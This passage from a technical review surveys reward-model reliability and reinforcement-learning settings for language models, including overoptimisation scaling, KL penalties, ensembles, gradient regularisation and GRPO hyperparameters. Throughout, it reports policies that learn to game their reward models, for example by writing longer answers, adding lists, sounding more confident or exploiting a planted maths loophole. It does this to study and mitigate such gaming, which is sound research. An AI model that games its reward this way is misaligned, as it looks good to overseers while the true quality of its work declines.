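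The table also shows why preference data should include the policy's own answers. The reward model trained only on those answers would rank last on a benchmark made from the dataset, but it was the most accurate learned model on the answers it would have to judge. Because variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, there may be no reward model that is best for every agent. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models. Which one raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and agents trained with it raised its score the most, but without a matching rise in true reward.

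### The seed

Reward models trained on the same data can disagree just because their seeds differ. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on validation data. For the largest models on the summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

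The reward models disagreed much more on answers chosen to score well. The researchers sampled many answers to each prompt and kept the one that a given reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored these answers much lower. With 16 answers per prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, so they overrated each other's top answers.

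As PPO trained a policy on one reward model, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data determine how a reward model scores answers like those in the data, but its scores for unfamiliar answers depend largely on chance, and training moves the policy towards unfamiliar answers. A developer who trains only one reward model therefore cannot tell which of the agent's habits come from the judges' preferences and which come from the seed.

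Averaging several reward models reduces these errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys later work that does this with less computation, for example by sharing most of the network or averaging the models' weights. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as the preference for lists.

### Benchmark scores and trained agents

A benchmark score is useful to developers if it predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores do this for best-of-N sampling, using 113 reward models. A fixed language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each reward model chose one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

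The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The weakest reward models produced weaker agents, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and most of these agents averaged about 60, similar to a model trained with DPO on the same kind of data.

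Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse agents. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models, even though both lines descended from the same pretrained Llama. It also happened, to a lesser extent, when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. The problem persisted with a weaker KL penalty. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than use the reward model itself.

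In best-of-N, only the ranking matters because the policy does not change. Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice in this setting. In PPO, the size of the score differences also matters, and the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the benchmark. The problem affects more than one benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of trained policies.

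### Combining several rewards

Developers often add several rewards together, such as those for correctness, style and length. If one of them varies over a much wider range than the others, it dominates the sum. Suppose four answers get 1, 0, 1 and 0 for correctness, and 2, 9, 3 and 8 for style. The totals are 3, 9, 4 and 8, so GRPO would reinforce the two incorrect answers.

*Two is better than one* (2026) measured this effect using a voting reward between 0 and 1 and a measure of the model's certainty on a different scale. When the researchers added the raw values, certainty had about ten times as much influence on the updates, and the agent did worse on later tests. To correct this, they subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation before adding the two. In the example above, this gives totals of −0.15, 0.15, 0.18 and −0.18, so a correct answer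 narrowly scores highest. Normalising gives the rewards equal influence, but developers still have to choose weights if one matters more.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that a slight change to one of several reward models caused a large change in the trained policy. The comparison involved only two trained models, so some of the difference may have come from chance.

A developer also has to decide whether to pay for a sub-goal when the agent fails at the main task. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, studied this while training a language model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. Its reward was:

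R = R_judgement + sign(R_judgement) · λ · R_tool

R_judgement is positive only if the final judgement is right, R_tool rewards the choice of a suitable search tool, and λ sets how much that choice is worth. The sign function is 1 for a right judgement and 0 otherwise, so a good search followed by a wrong judgement earns nothing. The alternative is simply to add the two rewards. In a simplified version, with 1 point for the judgement and 0.5 for the search, the rewards are:

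| What the model does | Search pays only if the judgement is right | Search always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable search, right judgement | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No search, right judgement | 1 | 1 |
| Suitable search, wrong judgement | 0 | 0.5 |
| No search, wrong judgement | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the third row, but that row matters a lot on difficult questions. If every attempt in a group ends in a wrong judgement, GRPO can learn nothing about judging from that group. But if searching always earns a reward, GRPO still reinforces the attempts in that group that searched, whether or not the search helped.

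In the experiment, the model rewarded for searching whether or not its judgement was right searched excessively. With no reward for searching, the model hardly searched, gave shorter responses and did noticeably worse. Rewarding searches only when the judgement was right avoided both problems. Doubling the weight of this reward, λ, from 0.5 to 1 made no significant difference, so the condition mattered more than the weight. The disadvantage of requiring a correct judgement is that the model gets no guidance on questions it always gets wrong.

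*GDPO* (2026) applies the same condition to length. An answer earns the length reward only if it is short enough and correct, so giving up quickly earns nothing.

### Penalising length

An unconditional length penalty is an obvious way to correct a reward model's preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested one by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using the reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran four seeds each with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

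As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. With no penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

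Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias leads the agent to exploit another. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so leaving out expressions of doubt can raise an answer's score as well as shorten it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out that shorter answers hurt accuracy in some other way. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight language models, answers that sided with a user who was in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, but the trained model showed no significant increase in it.

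Ayoub and colleagues used a discounted reward to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy. Their reward gave nothing for wrong answers, a condition this penalty lacks. The tasks and models also differed, so the condition may not be the whole explanation.

A reward model can also substitute one bias for another. Zhang and colleagues examined a reward model that its developers had retrained on data designed to remove several known biases. It chose bold text 77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

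Tests on fixed answers cannot reliably detect these problems. Lamparth and colleagues proved this with four cases that had the same reward model, the same correction and identical results on every possible test of this kind. Only the starting policy differed, yet the correction worked fully in one case, worked with a side effect in another, and did no good or caused harm in the other two. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery, along with true quality. They surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

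## How hard the agent is optimised against its reward model

A reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those it was trained on, so developers have to decide how much the policy may change to raise its score. They can limit the change with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. They can also improve the reward model, so that the policy can change more before quality falls.

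### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] over the answers y that π writes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If r(y) is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

To derive the formula for the best policy from the previous section, start by reweighting the reference policy:

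π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives:

J(π) = β·log Z − β · Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

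Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1. The best policy writes the better answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and over 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. Its distance from the reference is 0.11 nats at β = 1 and 0.69 nats at β = 0.1. An entropy bonus of the same strength would give the same percentages.

The same formula explains how a policy picks up its reward model's mistakes. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and the reward model ranks the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. If the penalty is weak, even a very rare mistake can dominate. Suppose the reference policy writes a flawed answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above every other answer. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy writes it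 about 2% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes almost nothing else, because the higher score multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by exp(20), or about 485 million.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

Researchers need to know the true quality of many answers to see when optimisation starts to do harm, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

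They used both PPO and best-of-n. The KL distance for best-of-n depends only on n, the number of answers sampled:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers moves the policy about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 about 10 nats.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed these curves:

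| Method | Gain in gold score | Distance d at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d·(a − b·d) | a / (2b) |
| Reinforcement learning | d·(a − b·log d) | exp(a/b − 1) |

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or when choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain would fall to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

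Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the example, halving b would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, a barely changed with reward model size, which made the peak easier to predict.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. However, PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

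Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of quality on average, so quality would never decline. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, but the policy can learn to make them far longer than is useful.

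Collecting new judgements of the current policy's answers should help with this. If developers retrain the reward model in k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance, the fitted curve predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, an assumption the researchers did not test.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, but in a separate test they varied its strength, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL distance. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL distance, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores.

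The penalty could still prevent harm, because a policy that settles near the peak is better than one that goes far past it, but it did not produce a higher gold score than stopping training at the right moment. The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's band also slows the policy's movement, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

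In similar work, Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out another weakness of comparisons along a single run. A policy that is still improving when it reaches a given KL distance may not be the best possible policy at that distance. They therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty strength until it had roughly settled.

### More preference data

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever their size. Above that threshold, more data improved all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To check whether the small datasets had given too few training steps, the researchers made four passes over the same data. This gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as much data did substantially better. The threshold may be specific to their setup, because larger models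 did not reach it with much less data, which contradicted some of their other results.

They did not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If K is the KL distance the developer allows and M the number of comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(K, log M)

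If the allowed distance, K, is small, it limits the gain, and more data will not help much. If K is large, the amount of data limits the gain, and moving further risks overoptimisation. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 11%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. However, log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic rules fitted that proxy almost equally well. The square-root rule fitted better for the larger proxies. The team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than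 training a new one, so the rule is better supported for best-of-n than for PPO.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to exploit them all at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here is an invented example for two answers:

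| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

One reward model greatly overrates answer B. The mean still prefers B, while the two cautious rules prefer A.

The researchers used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With best-of-n sampling and these noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the more cautious rules for combining them did not.

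With PPO, the cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large (0.2), which clearly lowered the score.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on preferences from human judges. Reward models that shared a pretraining run were too similar to each other, so they also built ensembles from five separate pretraining runs. In one summarisation test with best-of-n, the chosen summaries beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from a shared pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from separate runs. The gain is modest, and separate pretraining is expensive.

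Even with the more varied ensembles, PPO still produced the long summaries and frequent lists seen with single reward models, because all the members rewarded these habits. Far from their training data, reward models can give similar scores that are all wrong, so penalising disagreement does not correct these shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes them from harmless errors that shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally.

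A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward model can also miss reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they evaluated their policies with a language model that had not seen the preference data than when they used their own larger reward model.

### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

With reference resets, developers keep the KL penalty but replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds:

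π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

This is also the best policy for a single round with a penalty of β/k.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty with regular resets was equivalent in practice to a smaller fixed penalty. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts, using a gold reward model to measure quality. A run with a penalty of 0.3 and resets every 200 steps reached a similar proxy score to a run with a fixed penalty of 0.06, as the theory predicts. But the run with resets had a much higher gold score, and no fixed penalty matched it.

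The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/2, β/3 and so on whenever they would otherwise have reset the reference. This worked better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets. How the policy reached a given proxy score therefore affected its true quality, and the formula for the best policy cannot account for this.

The proposed explanation is based on how sharply the reward changes around the policy. If a slight change to an answer changes its score a lot, the score probably reflects a quirk of the reward model, since true quality should change more gradually. Late in each round, after the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. A reset then let training continue from this more reliable region.

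Gradient regularisation is meant to produce the same effect directly, by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. At each update, the program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and calculates it again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

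The researchers compared the methods on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge for both the preference data and the final test. These are the shares of answers that beat a reference answer, by size of model:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
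| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Every method used early stopping based on the win rate during training. The KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked only as a substitute for early stopping. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because the researchers tried several strengths of each penalty and kept the best.

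The whole process was run three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

Gradient regularisation had a larger advantage over a KL penalty when a small language model judged answers to maths problems. Without a penalty, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a similar run with a smaller model and no penalty, the gradient grew as reward hacking began, so its size might serve as a warning. But a reward model can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then lead the policy towards the error, and that a small gradient would be falsely reassuring.

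### Restricting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found a case where gradient regularisation only delayed reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. The main direction of the weight changes drifted much more in runs where the model exploited the loophole than in clean runs.

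One method first trains the model briefly on clean examples with correct solutions, then finds the few directions that account for most of the resulting change in the weights. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along these directions. Keeping one direction restricts the model most, and keeping ten gives it more freedom to learn.

The true reward, measured without the loophole, changed as follows:

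| Method | Peak | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All these runs also had a KL penalty of 0.001, which was far too weak to prevent the collapse.

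The results are preliminary and cover one model and one type of loophole. The new method also used clean examples, which the other methods did not. With five or ten directions, the model avoided the loophole for about 200 steps. Judging by the batch size, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the table ends at about the point where the protection began to weaken. With one direction, the model had still not fully exploited the loophole after 400 steps.

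### When the starting model is part of the problem

A KL penalty is most useful when the reference policy rarely makes the mistakes that the reward model overrates. If the mistakes are already common, the penalty can preserve them. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that a checking program accepts 10% of the time. Both earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A fifth of the accepted answers will still be wrong at any penalty strength.

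In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined how actual training departs from this rule. They trained a tiny network with 101,706 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem.

When the checker accepted a different mistake on each problem, training without a KL penalty mostly removed these mistakes, and accuracy reached 0.978. The problems share the network's weights, so when the checker rejected an answer to one problem, the update also made that answer less likely on others, including the problem where the checker accepted it. A KL penalty of 0.3 prevented this improvement and kept the share of accepted answers that were wrong at its starting level, with accuracy at only 0.821.

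The outcome also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, training made even these separate mistakes more common. When all the problems had the same accepted mistake, tripling the researchers' chosen learning rate turned a small average change into a large increase in wrong answers. Staying close to the starting model would have been better in such cases. The network is far too small to show how often either outcome occurs in large language models.

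The same experiment shows that the kind of error in a reward matters as well as the number of errors. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two mistakes for each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. They then corrected either the shared mistake or the specific ones, which removed the same number of errors in each case. Accuracy was 0.987 when they corrected the shared mistake and 0.909 when they corrected the specific ones. At the higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points.

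### When one control can replace another

Early stopping can replace a KL penalty if the penalty only makes the policy settle at an earlier point on the same training path. Developers then need a trustworthy measure of quality during training, such as human ratings of sampled answers. In the loophole experiment, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 0.505, not far below the best result of 0.541. But the proxy reward was still rising as the true reward collapsed, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the peak. A penalty works without monitoring during training, though developers need a similar measure of quality to choose its strength.

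A penalty can do more than early stopping if it changes the path the policy takes during training, as resets did in the summarisation experiments. Developers can test for this by comparing runs with and without the penalty at the same KL distance or proxy score. If the penalised run has higher true quality, stopping an ordinary run earlier will not reproduce the benefit.

A better reward model can let developers use a much smaller KL penalty. Ensembles, for example, allowed a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.2, but a stronger penalty cannot replace a better reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy under a KL penalty still maximises the wrong reward, only within a smaller range of policies. A well-chosen penalty or stopping point can keep the policy near the peak of the gold score, but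 a more accurate reward model can raise the peak. If the starting policy already makes the mistakes that the reward model favours, developers have to correct the reward. Retraining the reward model with more seeds will not help if every copy learns the same error.

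## Settings for training language models on checkable rewards

When a checking program replaces the reward model, as is common for maths and code, the reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Checkers can also have loopholes, but developers have less to design, so most of their choices are settings of the training algorithm, usually GRPO or a close variant.

In a group of G answers to the same question, GRPO gives answer i, with reward rᵢ, this advantage:

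Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the mean and s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The size of the advantage determines how much an update changes the probability of each token in the answer.

### Advantage scaling

Some variants of GRPO skip the division by s. These are the advantages of a right answer in a group of eight:

| Right answers in the group | Divided by s | Undivided |
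|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.125 |

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes a lone success in a group of eight answers count 2.65 times as much as a success in an evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times without the division. A group's total influence also depends on how many of its answers are right. With the division, the positive advantages add up to 2.65 for one success and 4 for four successes. Without it, they add up to 0.875 and 2. Evenly split groups have the most influence either way, as *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also shows, but dividing gives relatively more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

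Published advice on the division conflicts. The original GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the Dr. GRPO variant does not divide, and REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other techniques within one program, training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version, fresh from pretraining, and an aligned version, which already followed instructions and reasoned well. The training sets held 5,000 easy, medium or hard maths problems, and the tests covered six maths benchmarks.

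On easy problems, the models soon got nearly everything right, so the rewards within each group of answers hardly varied and their standard deviation, s, became tiny. Dividing by s made the updates too large and training unstable, and leaving out the division helped. On hard problems, the division made little difference. The most reliable version subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch, which scales all questions in a batch by the same amount.

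### Clip range

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping range, usually with an upper limit of 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 1% has a limit of 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so it has no effect. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, which can make the model's answers less varied. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the limit to 1.28 times the old probability.

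Liu and colleagues found that a higher clipping limit slowed the loss of variety in aligned models and improved their accuracy. It had little effect or did harm in base models, which rarely reached the limit (their clipping rate was about 0.3%). The best limit also depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter aligned model did best at 1.28, while the smaller one kept improving up to 1.32, the highest value tested, so its best value may be higher still.

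With the limit at 1.2, the tokens that most often reached it included "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. At 1.28, they were mostly common words such as "is" and "the". So a higher limit may let the model try more ways of continuing its reasoning.

### Averaging the loss

Developers also choose how to average the loss over tokens. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 900. The original GRPO averages within each answer first, so each token of the short answer has a weight of 1/200 and each token of the long one has a weight of 1/1,800. The long answer's penalty per token is therefore one-ninth as large. Averaging over all tokens together gives each a weight of 1/1,000, but the long answer then has nine times as much total influence as the short one.

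In experiments by Liu and colleagues, averaging over all tokens worked better for base models, while averaging within answers worked better for aligned models in most tests. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, reports that answers grew much longer with averaging over all tokens but stayed the same length with averaging within answers.

### Why the advice conflicted

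The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier papers disagreed because they had used different starting models and problems:

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| No division by the standard deviation | easy problems | hard problems (little difference) |
| Higher upper clip limit | aligned models | base models |
| Averaging over all tokens | base models | aligned models |
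| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | limit of 8,000 tokens | limit of 20,000 tokens (little benefit) |

The last technique depends on why answers are too long. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many of the cut-off answers were sound but unfinished, and counting them as wrong would give the model a misleading training signal. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, most of the cut-off answers were stuck in endless repetition.

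For base models, the researchers combined two techniques: normalizing rewards with the group's average and the batch's standard deviation, and averaging the loss over all tokens. This combination beat GRPO and DAPO, even though DAPO has several more components. However, the published configuration lists a single seed, and further training raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2%, so small differences between techniques for those models could be chance. All the models also came from one family.

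### Group size

Because a group with equal rewards teaches the model nothing, a difficult question is useful only if at least one answer succeeds. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, a group of G answers contains at least one success with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^G

When each sample has a 2% chance of success, a group of 8 has a 15% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) attributes GRPO's improvement with larger groups mainly to this higher chance.

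Larger groups look less attractive if the total number of answers is fixed. For example, 512 answers can be split into 64 groups of 8 or 8 groups of 64. At p = 2%, about 9.5 of the small groups would contain a success on average, but only 5.8 of the large ones.

The choice of group size also depends on computing time. *In-Context VLA* (2026) used GRPO to train a robot-control model and found that accuracy levelled off at groups of 16, while computing time kept rising with larger groups. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* learned fastest per update with groups of 32, but fastest per hour with groups of 8.

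*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to divide a compute budget between questions per batch, answers per question and number of updates. The experiments used about 120,000 hours of graphics-processor time on three language models. With 32 questions per batch, training with small groups of answers brought quick improvement but levelled off early, so the best group size rose with the budget. However, larger groups, of up to 2,048, never beat groups of 512, and on hard problems the best size levelled off sooner. When the hardware limited the total batch, the best split shifted from many questions with small groups to fewer questions with larger groups as the budget grew.

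With larger groups, the model became more reliable on easy problems it could already solve and found solutions to more of the hard problems.

### Counting successful groups

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a model must succeed at a rare action before reinforcement learning makes it common. The researchers built text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. The key sometimes fails by chance, and in a few games it never works and the player needs a hammer. If the key never works in 5% of games, switching to the hammer is the better choice after two failures. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games, so they could control how often the models had seen the switch.

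They then trained the models with GRPO and tested them on nine rules. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch:

D = Σᵢ n·(1 − (1 − qᵢ)^G)

Here qᵢ is the probability that the starting model switches at the right time and wins in one attempt at problem i, and n is the number of times each problem appears in training. With about 35 such groups, the run had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 groups and about nine in ten with 80.

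This count explains why large groups can do worse. Given the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Going through the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised successes from 1 run in 10 to all 10. No run had learned a rarer switch on the usual budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times that budget, almost exactly as predicted.

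Restarting training from the original model wasted progress. A single long run learned the switch in 9 of 10 cases. When the same budget was split into eight short runs, each starting from the original model, at least one succeeded in only 3 of 10 cases.

To see whether the result depended on their settings, the researchers repeated seven of these tests with twelve changes to the recipe. With the original, this made thirteen settings and 910 runs. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted success better than the number of winning attempts or of different problems solved. The changes only affected how many successful groups a run needed:

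| Change to the recipe | Successful groups needed, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, or plain gradient descent instead of Adam | two to three times as many |
| KL penalty | about 1.5 times as many |
| Advantages divided by the standard deviation | about 1.5 times as many |
| KL penalty and divided advantages together | about the same |
| No limit on gradient size, or a different model size | no detectable change |

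Using the KL penalty and the division together required roughly as many groups as using neither, whereas independent effects would have required about 2.25 times as many. Someone who tested one change at a time would have rejected both and missed the combination. A possible reason is that dividing enlarges the advantages of rare successes, which helps them overcome the pull of the penalty. However, the penalty's coefficient was 1, which is 25 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so the result may not hold at normal strengths.

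Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of a KL penalty also depends on how hard the problems are. On easy problems, combining the penalty with an entropy bonus worked best, because the model otherwise settled too soon on one way of answering. On hard problems, the combination made training unstable, and leaving out both worked better.

The puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 groups is specific to those puzzles. The fitted relationship also did not predict the results for lower learning rates or new model sizes. But *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows a similar dependence on rare successes in a model with a billion parameters. With a prompt that produced correct answers only 0.23% of the time, early updates averaged 0.6 correct answers among 256. After 80 updates, one seed reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%.

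### Learning rate and batch size

Learning rates for large language models are often around one millionth, and the highest safe rate varies between models. In *Ring-Zero*, rates of one, two and three millionths gave almost the same rewards and answer lengths. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), accuracy was 3.4 points lower at two millionths than at one millionth, and 11.1 points lower at three millionths. The larger drop is less certain because its confidence interval just includes zero.

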